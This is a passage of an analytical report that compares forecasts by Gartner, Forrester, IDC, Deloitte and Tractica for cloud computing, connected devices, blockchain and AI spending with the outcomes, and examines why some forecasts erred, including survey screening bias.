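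Gartner also seems to have moved some services from infrastructure to platforms. In April 2018 it expected platforms to earn $15 billion that year and infrastructure $41 billion. In late 2019, Gartner (2019) put the 2018 figures at $26 billion for platforms and $32 billion for infrastructure. Adding the two together is therefore a safer way to judge Gartner's forecasts. In October 2017 it forecast a combined $93 billion for 2020, and the outcome was $123 billion.

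The pandemic explains little of the underestimate. In November 2019, before the pandemic began, Gartner forecast $266 billion for 2020, only 1% below the $270 billion it first reported for that year. The pandemic may have changed what customers bought, though. SiliconANGLE (2021) noted that infrastructure spending was nearly 20% above that forecast, while spending on applications was $13 billion below it.

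### A good total with the wrong parts

Forrester's 2011 cloud forecast was about right for applications, and nearly all its error came from the other two layers. The infrastructure market was 13 times as large as Forrester predicted. Forrester expected that market to peak at $5.9 billion in 2014 and then decline (TahawulTech), but Amazon alone earned $12.2 billion from infrastructure in 2017, more than twice that peak (Gartner, 2018).

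Forrester's forecast for public infrastructure may be defensible, because Gartner may have counted as public infrastructure some services that Forrester forecast separately. Forrester expected customers to move from public infrastructure to "virtual private clouds", which outside suppliers also run but which offer more privacy and more control over where data is kept. SiliconIndia's *Global cloud computing market to touch $241 Billion by 2020* gives a separate forecast of $66 billion for these. If all $66 billion were added to Forrester's infrastructure forecast, the total would have been slightly too high.

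Most of Amazon's revenue should be compared with Forrester's public cloud forecast, because *Sizing the Cloud* (2011) treats Amazon's main computing service as the original model for public infrastructure. Leaving that revenue out would be too generous to the forecast. Forrester also raised its forecast for public platforms and infrastructure from $17 billion in 2011 to $44 billion in 2014 and $64 billion in 2016, so its analysts evidently thought the growth was in the public cloud.

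Forrester's forecast for applications was accurate partly by luck. It expected revenue to reach $93 billion in 2016, then grow only about 9% a year until 2020 as the market approached saturation. Gartner's figure for 2016 was $48 billion, but sales then grew by roughly 26% a year. Forrester predicted too much growth in the first five years and too little in the next four, and the two errors nearly cancelled out.

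The 2016 forecast is the clearest example of an accurate total with an inaccurate breakdown. Forrester's combined figure for the three layers was $219 billion, only 10% below Gartner's outcome. But its $155 billion for applications was 28% too high, and its $64 billion for platforms and infrastructure was just over half of Gartner's $123 billion. Measured against IDC's figures, the applications forecast was only 4% too high, but the forecast for platforms and infrastructure was still only 56% of the outcome. An investor choosing between a software company and a data-centre company would have needed the breakdown more than the total.

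### The ratios compared

The table compares the main forecasts with outcomes under the closest matching definition. Device outcomes come from IoT Analytics, except the one for IBM's forecast, and cloud outcomes come from Gartner's August 2021 figures. Using the corrected figure of 11.3 billion IoT devices in 2020 would raise the ratios for Gartner and IDC by about 4%.

| Forecaster and date | Years ahead | What the forecast covers | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
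|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, by 2012 | 3 or more | All connected devices, 2015 | 1,000 billion | 17.6 billion (2016) | 57 |
| Ericsson, 2010 | 10 | All connected devices, 2020 | 50 billion | 21.7 billion | 2.3 |
| Cisco, 2011 | 9 | All connected devices, 2020 | 50 billion | 21.7 billion | 2.3 |
| Machina Research, 2012 | 8 | Connected devices, apparently including phones, 2020 | 24 billion | 21.7 billion | 1.1 |
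| Ericsson, 2015 | 5 | All connected devices, 2020 | 26 billion | 21.7 billion | 1.2 |
| IHS Markit, cited in 2016 | 4 | All connected devices, 2020 | 30.7 billion | 21.7 billion | 1.4 |
| Gartner, 2014 | 6 | Devices without phones and computers, 2020 | 25 billion | 11.7 billion | 2.1 |
| Gartner, 2015 | 5 | Devices without phones and computers, 2020 | 20.8 billion | 11.7 billion | 1.8 |
| IDC, cited in 2016 | 4 | Devices without phones and computers, 2020 | 28.1 billion | 11.7 billion | 2.4 |
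| IoT Analytics, 2018 | 7 | Devices without phones and computers, 2025 | 21.5 billion | 21.1 billion | 1.02 |
| IoT Analytics, 2020 | 5 | Devices without phones and computers, 2025 | 30.9 billion | 21.1 billion | 1.46 |
| IoT Analytics, 2021 | 4 | Devices without phones and computers, 2025 | 27.1 billion | 21.1 billion | 1.28 |
| Forrester, 2011 | 9 | Cloud applications, platforms and infrastructure, 2020 | $149 billion | $244 billion | 0.61 |
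| Forrester, 2014 | 6 | Cloud applications, platforms and infrastructure, 2020 | $177 billion | $244 billion | 0.73 |
| Forrester, 2016 | 4 | Cloud applications, platforms and infrastructure, 2020 | $219 billion | $244 billion | 0.90 |
| Gartner, 2017 | 3 | Public cloud without advertising, 2020 | $260 billion | $314 billion | 0.83 |

The 16 rows are not independent tests, because several come from the same firm and they share only a few outcomes. Machina's forecast, made only a year after Cisco's, came within about 11% of the outcome, so the large errors for devices were avoidable.

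### Why the errors ran in opposite directions

Cloud suppliers mostly took over spending that already existed. A company that rents storage can stop buying its own, so it needs no new budget. Bartels told Computerworld in 2014 that the cloud was starting to replace existing technology, having previously complemented it. Two years later, Forrester's *The US Leads In Public Cloud Services* reported that cloud applications had depressed sales of software licences and that cloud platforms had disrupted the market for servers and storage.

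Gartner calculated that 17% of spending on infrastructure, middleware, applications and business processes had moved to the cloud by 2016. It put the cloud market that year at $129 billion, excluding advertising, so the existing budget for these categories was roughly $760 billion. Forrester's forecast of $159 billion for 2020 was only about a fifth of that, which left plenty of room for cloud spending to exceed the forecast.

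The device forecasts depended much more on new demand. Evans expected sensors in cows, shoes and trees, few of which had been connected to anything before. Someone had to invent each product, and then customers had to find it worth buying. Hatton (2020), in *The Internet of Things Myth part 1*, blames the missed forecast partly on the idea that everything would and should be connected. Evans told IEEE Spectrum in 2016 that no one knew whether connected pets would catch on.

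The devices that succeeded fit this explanation. Utilities were the largest users in Gartner's 2019 figures, with 1.37 billion of the 5.8 billion business and automotive devices, mainly because of electricity meters. A utility has to buy meters anyway, so a smart meter replaces an existing purchase, just as rented storage does.

Replacement doesn't explain why Forrester was so wrong about infrastructure in particular. Its analysts had expected falling prices to shrink that market, but revenue falls only if prices drop faster than use grows. CRN's *Forrester Researcher Projects Cloud Hyper-Growth Through 2020* reports a later Forrester estimate that the share of companies using cloud platforms and infrastructure had risen from 10% to 33% in four years. Many of those companies presumably also used more each year.

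Cloud revenue also grew partly because suppliers changed how they sold existing products. Gartner attributed faster growth in cloud applications in 2017 partly to software companies delivering nearly all their extensions and add-ons as online services. A similar change in sales methods could not add billions of connected devices.

The period a forecast covers also matters. At the end of 2011, Forrester reviewed its ten predictions about cloud computing for that year. It judged four correct, five incomplete and one wrong, and concluded that markets move much more slowly than its analysts would like. Forrester had been too optimistic about the cloud's progress over one year, but a forecast it made around the same time was far too pessimistic about the cloud's size nine years later.

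## How did surveys and forecasts of blockchain compare with its use?

A blockchain is a digital ledger that several organisations share. Each keeps a copy, and none can change the ledger alone. Its promoters expected firms to use it to track goods, settle payments and prove ownership without paying a bank or other intermediary to vouch for each deal.

### Deloitte's three surveys

Deloitte, which advises companies on blockchain projects, surveyed executives about the technology every year from 2018 to 2020. Deloitte (2020) reported that 39% of 1,488 respondents in 14 countries, including Canada, had already brought blockchain "into production", up from 23% a year earlier. Deloitte called the change "a substantial jump in blockchain adoption".

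The chart behind that claim starts in 2019, although the same publication's charts of attitudes go back to 2018. Deloitte's *Breaking blockchain open* (2018) reported the missing 2018 figure as 34%. The results for individual countries changed even more.

| Respondents with blockchain in production | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries surveyed | 34% | 23% | 39% |
| China | Nearly 50% | 16% | 59% |
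| United States | 14% | 29% | 31% |
| Israel | Not surveyed | 2% | 40% |

Deloitte's survey results imply that half of large Chinese firms had working blockchain systems in 2018, a sixth in 2019 and three-fifths in 2020, which is hard to believe. Deloitte surveyed about 200 people in China each year, and a random sample of that size would usually come within seven points of the true rate, so chance can't explain these swings. The Israeli samples had only about 50 people, so the rise from 2% in 2019 to 40% in 2020 means that the number who said yes went from one to 20. Deloitte was probably reaching different kinds of people each year.

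Deloitte interpreted both a fall and a rise in the overall figure favorably. After the fall, Deloitte (2019) suggested that signs of caution might reflect the technology's health, and after the rise it concluded that higher production was "here to stay".

Respondents' plans did not predict the next survey's results well. In 2018 a further 41% expected their organisations to bring blockchain into production within a year. If all those organisations had done so, about 75% of respondents in a similar sample would have reported blockchain in production in 2019. Deloitte also acknowledged in 2018 that its survey two years earlier had suggested faster adoption than occurred.

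The spending plans are even harder to believe. In early 2019 about 40% of Deloitte's 1,386 respondents expected their organisations to invest at least $5 million in blockchain over the next 12 months. Those roughly 550 organisations would together have spent at least $2.8 billion, more than the $2.7 billion that IDC estimated for worldwide blockchain spending in 2019, according to EMSNow's *IDC Reports Worldwide Blockchain Spending to Slow Down to US$ 4.3 Billion*. IDC may have left out some costs that executives counted, such as their own staff, but a few hundred organisations are still very unlikely to have spent that much.

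### Who could take part

Deloitte accepted only respondents who had at least a broad understanding of blockchain and could comment on their organisation's investment plans. In 2020 it also recruited 100 people from blockchain development projects that had received at least $3 million in venture funding in the past year, and counted them among its 1,488 respondents. In 2019 it surveyed 31 blockchain start-ups but kept them out of the main results.

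The 100 developers in the 2020 survey made little difference to its result, and matter much less than the rule that every respondent had to understand blockchain. Even if all 100 had blockchain in production, about 480 of the other 1,388 respondents, or 35%, did too. Among respondents at companies with more than $100 million in revenue, a group that probably excludes nearly all the start-ups, the share was 41%.

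Deloitte surveyed only executives with a broad understanding of blockchain, but it sometimes overlooked this restriction when interpreting the results. Its 2018 publication noted that four in five Canadian executives claimed an excellent understanding of blockchain, and cited Canada's "elevated level of education" in the technology.

### The official figure from Canada

Deloitte wrote in its 2018 survey that nearly half of Canadian firms planned to put blockchain into production in the next calendar year. Statistics Canada's *Digital technology and Internet use, 2021* (2022) reported that less than 1% of Canadian businesses used blockchain in 2021.

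The Canadian statistic and Deloitte's 39% describe different groups of firms:

| | Deloitte, 2020 | Statistics Canada, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 14, with 116 respondents in Canada | Canada |
| Firm size | 77% had revenue of at least $100 million | All had at least five employees |
| Period | February and March 2020 | The year 2021 |
| Sample | 1,488 people who already understood blockchain | About 14,000 firms from the official business register, of which 73% responded |
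| Result | 39% had it in production | Less than 1% used it |

The dates make the gap harder to explain, since use should have grown between the two surveys. Differences between countries can't explain much of it either, because even the American figure in Deloitte's survey was 31%.

Firm size probably explains more of the gap. In the same Canadian survey, 4% of all businesses and 20% of large ones used AI. If blockchain use rose with size in the same proportion, somewhat less than 5% of large Canadian businesses would have used it. That is only a guess, but if it is right, most of the gap remains unexplained.

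A Gartner survey is a closer comparison because it also covered senior technology managers in many countries. Gartner (2018) found that only 1% of chief information officers (CIOs) reported any blockchain adoption, compared with Deloitte's 34% that same spring. Another 8% were experimenting or planning to start soon, and 77% had no interest or no plans. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Blockchain Adoption Abysmally Low* (2018) gives the sample as 3,160 CIOs in 98 countries.

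A year later the gap was narrower but still large. *The Real Business of Blockchain*, by the Gartner analysts Furlonger and Uzureau, reports that 3% of 2,871 CIOs in Gartner's 2019 survey had a live blockchain, compared with 23% of Deloitte's respondents. The book describes blockchain as one of the most popular subjects among Gartner's clients, so Gartner also had blockchain advice to sell, yet it published far lower figures. Gartner's survey asked CIOs about technology in general, so they didn't need to know or care about blockchain to take part.

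### How screening can turn 1% into 39%

A screening question has its largest effect when a technology is rare. Let *u* be the share of firms that use it, *s* the share of users who pass the screen and *t* the share of non-users who pass. Then:

- measured rate = (*u* × *s*) ÷ (*u* × *s* + (1 − *u*) × *t*)

Suppose that 1% of firms use blockchain, and that all of them pass a survey's screening, along with 1.6% of non-users. Out of 100,000 firms, the survey would include all 1,000 users and about 1,580 of the 99,000 non-users. Users would then make up 39% of the sample, even if every answer were correct.

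This is an illustration and not a reconstruction of Deloitte's sample. If more non-users pass, or if more firms really use the technology, the result changes considerably:

| Share of non-users who pass | Measured rate if 1% of firms use it | Measured rate if 5% of firms use it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no screening) | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 9% | 34% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% |
| 3.4% | 23% | 61% |
| 1.6% | 39% | 77% |

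The middle column also shows why a trend from a screened survey can mislead. If true use stays at 1% but the share of non-users who pass the screening question falls from 3.4% to 1.6%, the measured rate rises from 23% to 39%. A surveyor could cause such a fall without noticing, by changing recruitment companies or rewording the question.

Readers could undo the effect if surveyors published how many people they turned away. As long as every user passes the screen:

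- true rate = measured rate × share of all firms that passed

In the first example, 2.6% of firms passed the screen, and 39% of those is about 1% of firms. This calculation corrects only for the screen. If a surveyor approached mainly large firms or its own clients, the result would still describe only those firms.

### Two Gartner forecasts for 2025

Gartner's forecasts of blockchain's value were much less cautious than its CIO surveys. In mid-2019, Gartner (2019) predicted that blockchain would add slightly more than $176 billion in business value by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030. That October, Gartner (2019) repeated the $3.1 trillion forecast but expected "half of it by 2025", or about $1.55 trillion, nearly nine times the earlier figure for the same year.

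Adding up the years doesn't reconcile the $176 billion and $1.55 trillion figures. *Blockchain technology*, a set of Gartner slides (Struck, 2019), charts the forecast from 2018 onward. Eight years at the 2025 level of $176 billion would total only $1.4 trillion, and the earlier years on the chart are far lower. The slides put the value at $38 billion in 2021, at the end of a first phase, and $360 billion in 2026, at the end of a second. Those values are consistent with the $176 billion figure but not the $1.55 trillion one.

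The October figure was therefore probably a mistake, but not a press officer's error, because Furlonger and Uzureau also give it in their book, which Gartner was launching that month. CIO Australia's *Early blockchain success will be limited*, an article about research by Furlonger himself and another Gartner analyst, reported the lower figure.

The difference affects how soon anyone could have checked the forecast. In the October version, half the value was due within six years. In the earlier version, only 6% was due by 2025, and the rest depended on growth of almost 80% a year for the next five years.

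Although 2025 has passed, nobody can say which figure was closer, because business value has no agreed measure. According to CIO Australia, Gartner counted higher revenue from existing business, revenue from new kinds of business, lower operating costs, freed-up capital, and improvements in indirect costs such as customer experience. Companies don't report these gains separately, and no statistical agency collects them.

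Even a company that disclosed its accounts would have to estimate what it would have earned without blockchain. Furlonger and Uzureau write that ordinary data systems could have done as well or better in 85% of the projects they describe. If a port saves $1 million by replacing paper forms with a blockchain, but a normal database would have saved as much, the blockchain has added nothing. An analyst who compares the port's costs before and after the change would still credit blockchain with the full $1 million.

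It is also unclear whose gains count as business value. Suppose an importer stops paying a bank $100 to guarantee a shipment because a blockchain now does the job. The importer gains $100 and the bank loses $100 in revenue. An analyst could report $100 of business value, or could subtract the bank's lost revenue, add back the costs it no longer has, and report much less.

Spending gives a rough idea of what is plausible. In 2021 IDC expected the world to spend nearly $19 billion on blockchain in 2024, according to EMSNow's *Global Spending on Blockchain Solutions Forecast to be Nearly $19 Billion*. The October forecast implies about $80 of value in 2025 for every dollar of that spending, and the earlier one about $9. This is a reason to doubt the October forecast, but it doesn't show that the earlier one was right.

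### IDC's spending forecasts

Spending is easier to measure than business value, so it should be possible to check IDC's forecasts. In August 2019, IDC forecast that blockchain spending would rise from $2.7 billion that year to $15.9 billion in 2023, according to BizTechReports' *New IDC Spending Guide Sees Strong Growth in Blockchain Solutions*. Ledger Insights reported that IDC cut the 2023 figure to $14.4 billion after the pandemic began. Later in 2020, IDC forecast $17.9 billion for 2024, according to FutureCIO's *Banks and manufacturers to lead blockchain search, says IDC*. In 2021, it raised the 2024 figure to nearly $19 billion.

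IDC doesn't appear to have published comparable figures for what firms actually spent in 2023 or 2024. Its early estimates stayed close to the original forecast. Steady growth from $2.7 billion to $15.9 billion would have meant about $4.2 billion in 2020, and IDC's two estimates for that year were $4.3 billion and $4.1 billion. But IDC made both before the year was over, and they are weak evidence of whether growth of around 50% a year continued.

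IDC wrote in a blog post that the blockchain market had "evolved slowly" and that many suppliers were playing down their blockchain products, but it kept a forecast of 46.4% annual growth for five years. It argued that particular uses were still advancing steadily and that the pandemic had exposed weaknesses in supply chains that blockchain might fix.

### Container shipping and TradeLens

IDC also predicted that blockchain would track 85% of the world's container shipping, which is easier to check. Unlock Blockchain reports this prediction alongside a date of 2023, while the headline of Ledger Insights' *IDC China blockchain predictions* gives 2024.

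The prediction had some basis. The shipping company Maersk and the technology company IBM had announced a blockchain platform called TradeLens in 2018. Two more of the largest container carriers finished connecting to it in October 2020. IBM's *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers* (2020) reported that data on nearly half of the world's cargo was available on the platform. As late as March 2022, Furlonger and Uzureau (2022) cited TradeLens as evidence that blockchain was succeeding, because it processed more than 700 million shipping events a year.

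Eight months later, Maersk and IBM decided to close TradeLens. Reuters' *Maersk, IBM discontinue shipping blockchain platform* (2022) reported that it would shut by the end of March 2023. In the companies' statement, *Maersk and IBM to discontinue TradeLens, a blockchain-enabled global trade platform*, a Maersk executive said that the platform worked but that the industry had not collaborated fully enough to make it commercially viable.

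IDC's prediction almost certainly failed. Other blockchain platforms may have tracked containers after TradeLens closed, but they would have had to replace it and nearly double its coverage within about two years at most for the prediction to come true.

Much of the difficulty was that a shipping ledger is of little use until rival carriers, ports and customs offices join it, whereas a company can rent cloud storage without asking its competitors. In the research CIO Australia covered, Furlonger and his colleague had pointed out that many blockchain projects would bring a return only once others adopted the same system. The platform's data covered nearly half the world's cargo, but that share measured how much information carriers had made available, not how much customers would pay for it.

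### Warnings that proved sound

Some of the same publishers gave good warnings. In the mid-2019 release that contained the $176 billion forecast, Gartner predicted that by 2021, 90% of existing corporate blockchain platforms would need replacing within 18 months. Struck advised companies to prepare to move off the systems they had installed. Nobody seems to have counted how many platforms firms replaced, but a buyer who followed this advice would have avoided a long commitment to an unproven product. CIO Australia also reported that Gartner expected companies to maintain fewer than 12% of trial projects over two years.

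CIOs' expectations were less reliable. Gartner (2019) reported in September that about 3% of CIOs had a live blockchain system and 60% expected some adoption within three years.

The share of Deloitte's respondents who agreed that blockchain was "overhyped" also rose, from 39% in 2018 to 43% in 2019 and 54% in 2020. In 2020, 88% agreed that it would eventually achieve mainstream adoption, so at least 42% agreed with both statements. Deloitte reported the doubts about blockchain but treated them as a caution alongside its growth in production.

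A survey question that made respondents choose between technologies gave a more realistic result. For its 2019 survey, Gartner asked CIOs which technology they expected to be a "game changer" for their organisation. Among the largest group, the 2,329 CIOs at organisations with typical performance, 25% chose AI and 4% chose blockchain, according to Struck's slides. In Deloitte's 2019 survey, 53% of respondents called blockchain one of their organisation's top five priorities.

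## How have forecasts about AI itself fared?

Few forecasts about AI have reached their target year, and some that have can't be checked because nobody can measure the outcome. The clearest errors concern data centres, where IDC's forecasts for 2028 proved too low within about a year. Forecasts of what users would spend on AI are harder to judge. Firms' expectations of their own AI use over the next six months have been fairly accurate.

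### Early forecasts of the AI market

In August 2016 the research firm Tractica forecast that annual AI revenue would reach $36.8 billion by 2025. Emerj, which publishes research on AI in business, describes this as revenue from the "direct and indirect application of AI software". Tractica then raised its forecast for 2025 four times in less than three years.

The table's first row comes from Tractica's *Artificial Intelligence Revenue to Reach $36.8 Billion Worldwide by 2025*, and the second comes from Datamation. The other rows come from three more Tractica announcements: *Artificial Intelligence Software Market Reach $89.8 Billion Annual Worldwide Revenue* (2017), *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $105.8 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue*, and *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $118.6 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* (2019).

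| Date of forecast | Starting figure | Forecast for 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $0.64 billion in 2016 | $36.8 billion | 57% |
| Spring 2017 | $1.4 billion in 2016 | $59.8 billion | 52% |
| December 2017 | $3.2 billion in 2016 | $89.8 billion | 45% |
| 2018 | $8.1 billion in 2018 | $105.8 billion | 44% |
| May 2019 | $9.5 billion in 2018 | $118.6 billion | 43% |

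Tractica's forecast more than tripled, but the growth rate fell with each revision, so the whole increase came from higher starting figures. Its estimate for 2016 rose fivefold in 16 months. One likely reason is that the firm added up individual uses of AI, and its list of uses grew from 191 to 266 over the same period. A longer list can raise the total even if no customer spends more.

Tractica's forecasts for 2025 can be compared with two figures from Gartner (2026). Gartner put spending on AI models and platforms at $39 billion, which is close to Tractica's first forecast and a third of its last. It put spending on AI software at $283 billion, nearly eight times the first forecast and more than twice the last. The $39 billion figure leaves out applications, which Tractica meant to count, while the $283 billion figure includes ordinary software to which suppliers have added AI features.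 A fair figure for comparison probably lies between the two. If so, the first forecast was too low, but the last could have been too low or too high.

Expectations for hardware were too low. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, used the 2016 forecast to estimate that the chip maker Nvidia could be earning $5 billion a year from deep learning by 2025, "and perhaps much more". Gartner (2025) estimated 2025 spending on AI chips at $209 billion, and Nvidia is the largest supplier.

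In October 2016, IDC's *Worldwide Cognitive Systems and Artificial Intelligence Revenues Forecast to Surge* predicted growth from nearly $8 billion that year to more than $47 billion in 2020. Axios reported an updated forecast of $46 billion. IDC later estimated AI spending in 2024 at $235 billion. Spending would have had to grow by about 50% a year to reach that level from $47 billion in 2020, and even faster from a much lower figure. This suggests that the forecast was not far too high, but only weakly, because the later estimate may cover more products.

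### Forecasts of business value

In April 2018, Gartner (2018) forecast that AI would produce $3.9 trillion of business value in 2022, from better customer experience, new revenue and lower costs. As with blockchain, nobody collects the data needed to check the forecast.

The forecast looks high, since it equaled about 4% of world output. In September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. A few very large companies could still have gained a lot, for example by using AI to choose which adverts people see.

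Gartner (2019) made a second forecast of this kind, for AI that assists human workers. It predicted $2.9 trillion of business value and 6.2 billion hours of worker productivity in 2021. About three million full-time employees work that many hours in a year. Even at $100 an hour, those hours would be worth only $620 billion, so nearly four-fifths of the predicted value would have had to come from something else.

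According to ICTbusiness, Gartner expected AI's business value to follow an S-shaped curve and flatten after 2020, with low growth for the next few years. Nobody can check the forecast for business value, but spending on AI did not flatten. Gartner's September 2025 figures show it growing by 50% that year. Generative AI had become popular in the meantime, and the AI systems of 2018 gave little indication of how large that market would be.

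### Spending on data centres

IDC regularly estimates spending on AI infrastructure, which it defines as servers and storage for AI. It raised its forecasts several times between late 2024 and April 2026.

| Date of forecast | Latest spending IDC reported | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $31.8 billion in the first half of 2024 | $107 billion in 2028 |
| February 2025 | $47.4 billion in the first half of 2024 | $223 billion in 2028 |
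| October 2025 | $82.0 billion in the second quarter of 2025 | $758 billion in 2029 |
| February 2026 | $86 billion in the third quarter of 2025 | $902 billion in 2029 |
| April 2026 | $318 billion in all of 2025 | More than $1 trillion in 2029 |

The first two rows come from IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $100B USD Mark* and *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $200Bn USD Mark* (2025). The second forecast for 2028 is more than double the first, though they were published only about three months apart. Roughly half of the increase came from IDC raising its estimate for the first half of 2024 by 49%, and the rest came from faster expected growth.

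Both forecasts were too low. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) put spending at $153 billion in 2024 and $318 billion in 2025. By that count, spending in 2024 was already above the level that IDC predicted in November 2024 for 2028. Spending passed the second forecast in 2025, three years early.

IDC had expected growth in AI infrastructure spending to slow in late 2025 and early 2026, but it dropped that forecast in *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025), citing growing orders and plans among suppliers and buyers.

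IDC has also overestimated spending. In *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*, published after 2025 had ended, Fernandez (2026) expected spending of $334 billion for that year, 5% more than IDC counted two months later.

AI infrastructure spending will have to rise sharply after the first quarter to meet IDC's current forecast for 2026. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) raised the forecast from $487 billion to $497 billion, although first-quarter spending was $89.7 billion, the same as in the previous quarter. The other three quarters would have to average about $136 billion.

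IDC put sales of all servers in the second quarter of 2026 at $166 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Global server spend up 52% to record USD 166 bln in Q2*. If AI servers made up about 73% of sales, as they did a year earlier, they brought in about $122 billion. But IDC attributed the growth partly to higher prices, so capacity probably grew less than spending did.

### Gartner's revisions for 2026

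Gartner has also repeatedly raised its forecast for total AI spending in 2026. The table separates spending on infrastructure from all other AI spending. Infrastructure includes chips, servers, rented computing and devices such as smartphones.

| Date of forecast | All AI spending in 2026 | Infrastructure and devices | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $2,023 billion | $1,173 billion | $850 billion |
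| January 2026 | $2,528 billion | $1,366 billion | $1,161 billion |
| May 2026 | $2,596 billion | $1,432 billion | $1,164 billion |
| November 2026 | $2,746 billion | $1,563 billion | $1,183 billion |

The November figures come from a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026). IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026) gives the total forecast in September as $2.7 trillion, so all four revisions were upward.

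The large increase between September 2025 and January 2026 is partly due to a change of definition. More than half of it came from AI services, and Gartner raised its estimate of AI services for 2025 by a similar proportion at the same time. Gartner also rearranged its categories. Its total for 2025 rose from $1.48 trillion to $1.76 trillion, but for the same reason, this doesn't show that the September forecast was 16% too low.

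Infrastructure and devices account for about 90% of the increase in Gartner's AI spending forecast between January and November. The forecast for everything else rose by only about $21 billion, even though the November table includes a new $30 billion category, AI agents and assistants. Gartner evidently found that companies were building more than it had expected, but not that customers were buying more AI software and services.

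Gartner's forecasts of total data-centre spending also rose. In February, W.Media's *Total data center spending to surpass US$ 650 billion in 2026* reported the forecast in its title. BizTechReports (2026) reported Gartner's next forecast, more than $788 billion, and in July IANS's *AI investments to drive global IT spending to $6.37 trillion* (2026) reported $822 billion. These totals include equipment for purposes other than AI.

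AI servers had the largest error of any category. In September 2025 Gartner expected buyers to spend $330 billion on them in 2026. By November 2026 it expected $528 billion, 60% more, and cited rising server prices as one reason for continued growth. Its forecast for rented AI computing rose by much less, from $37.5 billion to $42.3 billion (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Global AI-optimised IaaS spending to rise 96% in 2026 to $42 billion*).

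Gartner's figure of $528 billion for AI servers is close to IDC's $497 billion for AI servers and storage, even though Gartner's total for infrastructure and devices is about three times IDC's total for infrastructure.

### Spending by users of AI

Technology companies that sell computing or online services to others made 87% of AI infrastructure purchases in the second quarter of 2025, according to IDC. If too few people use these services, the forecasts of infrastructure spending will still have been correct, but the owners will have to write off some of the equipment. Gartner warned in October 2026 that more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending could be at risk of such write-offs by the end of 2030.

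Forecasts of spending on generative AI models are closer to a measure of use, and Gartner's have moved both up and down. For 2026 it forecast $25.8 billion in September 2025, $26.4 billion in January, $32.6 billion in May and $28.3 billion in July. The July forecast was 13% lower than May's even though Gartner raised its growth rate for 2026 from 110% to 117%, because it had also cut its estimate for 2025 from $15.5 billion to $13.0 billion. IANS reported the higher growth rate as an increase.

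All four forecasts are well below the roughly $44 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had in early 2026. Gartner's new category for agents and assistants may explain some of this gap, if it includes chatbot subscriptions. Gartner's figures for models, agents and assistants together come to $58 billion for 2026.

Even $58 billion is small compared with technology companies' spending on equipment. It is about an eighth of IDC's forecast for AI infrastructure. The true ratio is probably less extreme, because users also pay for AI in other ways, such as through office software with AI features.

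Headlines about "generative AI spending" can hide this difference. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that this spending would reach $644 billion that year. Six months later, it put spending on the models themselves at $14.2 billion, about 2% of that total. Gartner doesn't seem to have published a later total using the March definition, so the $644 billion forecast can't be checked.

In May 2026 John-David Lovelock of Gartner predicted that 2026 would be the "inflection year" in which businesses outside the technology industry would start to spend heavily. Gartner forecast $1,039 billion of spending on AI software and services for the year. By November the figure was $1,034 billion. Business spending may still have grown quickly, as Gartner had forecast, but no faster than Gartner expected.

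IDC's forecasts for total AI spending have risen more steeply. Its *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) implied about $390 billion for 2026. A chart from IDC (2026) appears to show $940 billion for 2026 and $2.1 trillion for 2029. The total also includes infrastructure, so much of this rise may again come from data centres.

### Firms' expectations of their own AI use

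The BTOS asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to use it in the next six months. Comparing the expected rate of use with the actual rate six months later gives three tests of their forecasts.

| When firms answered | Rate of use at the time | Expected within six months | Rate six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 (old question) | About 7% | About 9% | About 9% |
| November 2025 | 17.3% | About 21% | 19.8% |
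| Early May 2026 | 19.8% | 23% at most | 25.0% |

In the first test, Allen found that use at the end of June 2025 was in line with expectations. In the second, Goldschlag, of the think tank EIG, calculated that firms expected AI use to rise by about four percentage points, but it rose by 2.5. In the third, U.S. Census Bureau surveys from December 2025 to May 2026 found that between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI. The rate was already 24.6% by 4 October, before the Bureau changed the name of the technology in its question.

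Firms were slightly too optimistic in November 2025 and too cautious the following spring. In all three tests, their expectations were closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been, but they were not clearly better than extending the recent trend. AI use had been rising by about two points every six months before November 2025. Extending that trend would have predicted about 19.3% for May, which was closer to the outcome than the firms' 21%, and about 22.3% for November 2026, which was slightly worse than the firms' expectations.

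Firms' expectations may be most useful when the trend in AI use is about to change. Goldschlag notes that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise faster in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend. Actual use sped up about six months later, at the start of 2025.

The expected and actual totals can match even when many firms don't do what they planned. Suppose 9% of firms expect to use AI, but a third of them don't, and an equal number of other firms start using it unexpectedly. The expected and actual rates will both be 9%. The published totals are therefore a reasonable guide to how many firms will use AI, but not to which ones.

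Respondents also had an easy prediction to make. Many of those who expected to use AI already did, and a firm can start with a free chatbot in minutes. By contrast, Deloitte's respondents, who greatly overestimated how much of their blockchain plans they would carry out, had to predict whether they would complete a large technical project.

### Accuracy by horizon and by quantity

The table divides each forecast by the outcome, as for connected devices and cloud computing. It divides IDC's forecasts for 2028 by spending in 2025, so the final ratios will be lower unless spending falls below that level.

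| Forecaster and date | Time ahead | Quantity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractica, 2016 | 9 years | AI software revenue, 2025 | 0.13 to 0.94 |
| Tractica, 2019 | 6 years | AI software revenue, 2025 | 0.42 to 3.0 |
| Gartner, 2018 | 4 years | Business value of AI, 2022 | No measurable outcome |
| Gartner, 2019 | 2 years | Business value of assistive AI, 2021 | No measurable outcome |
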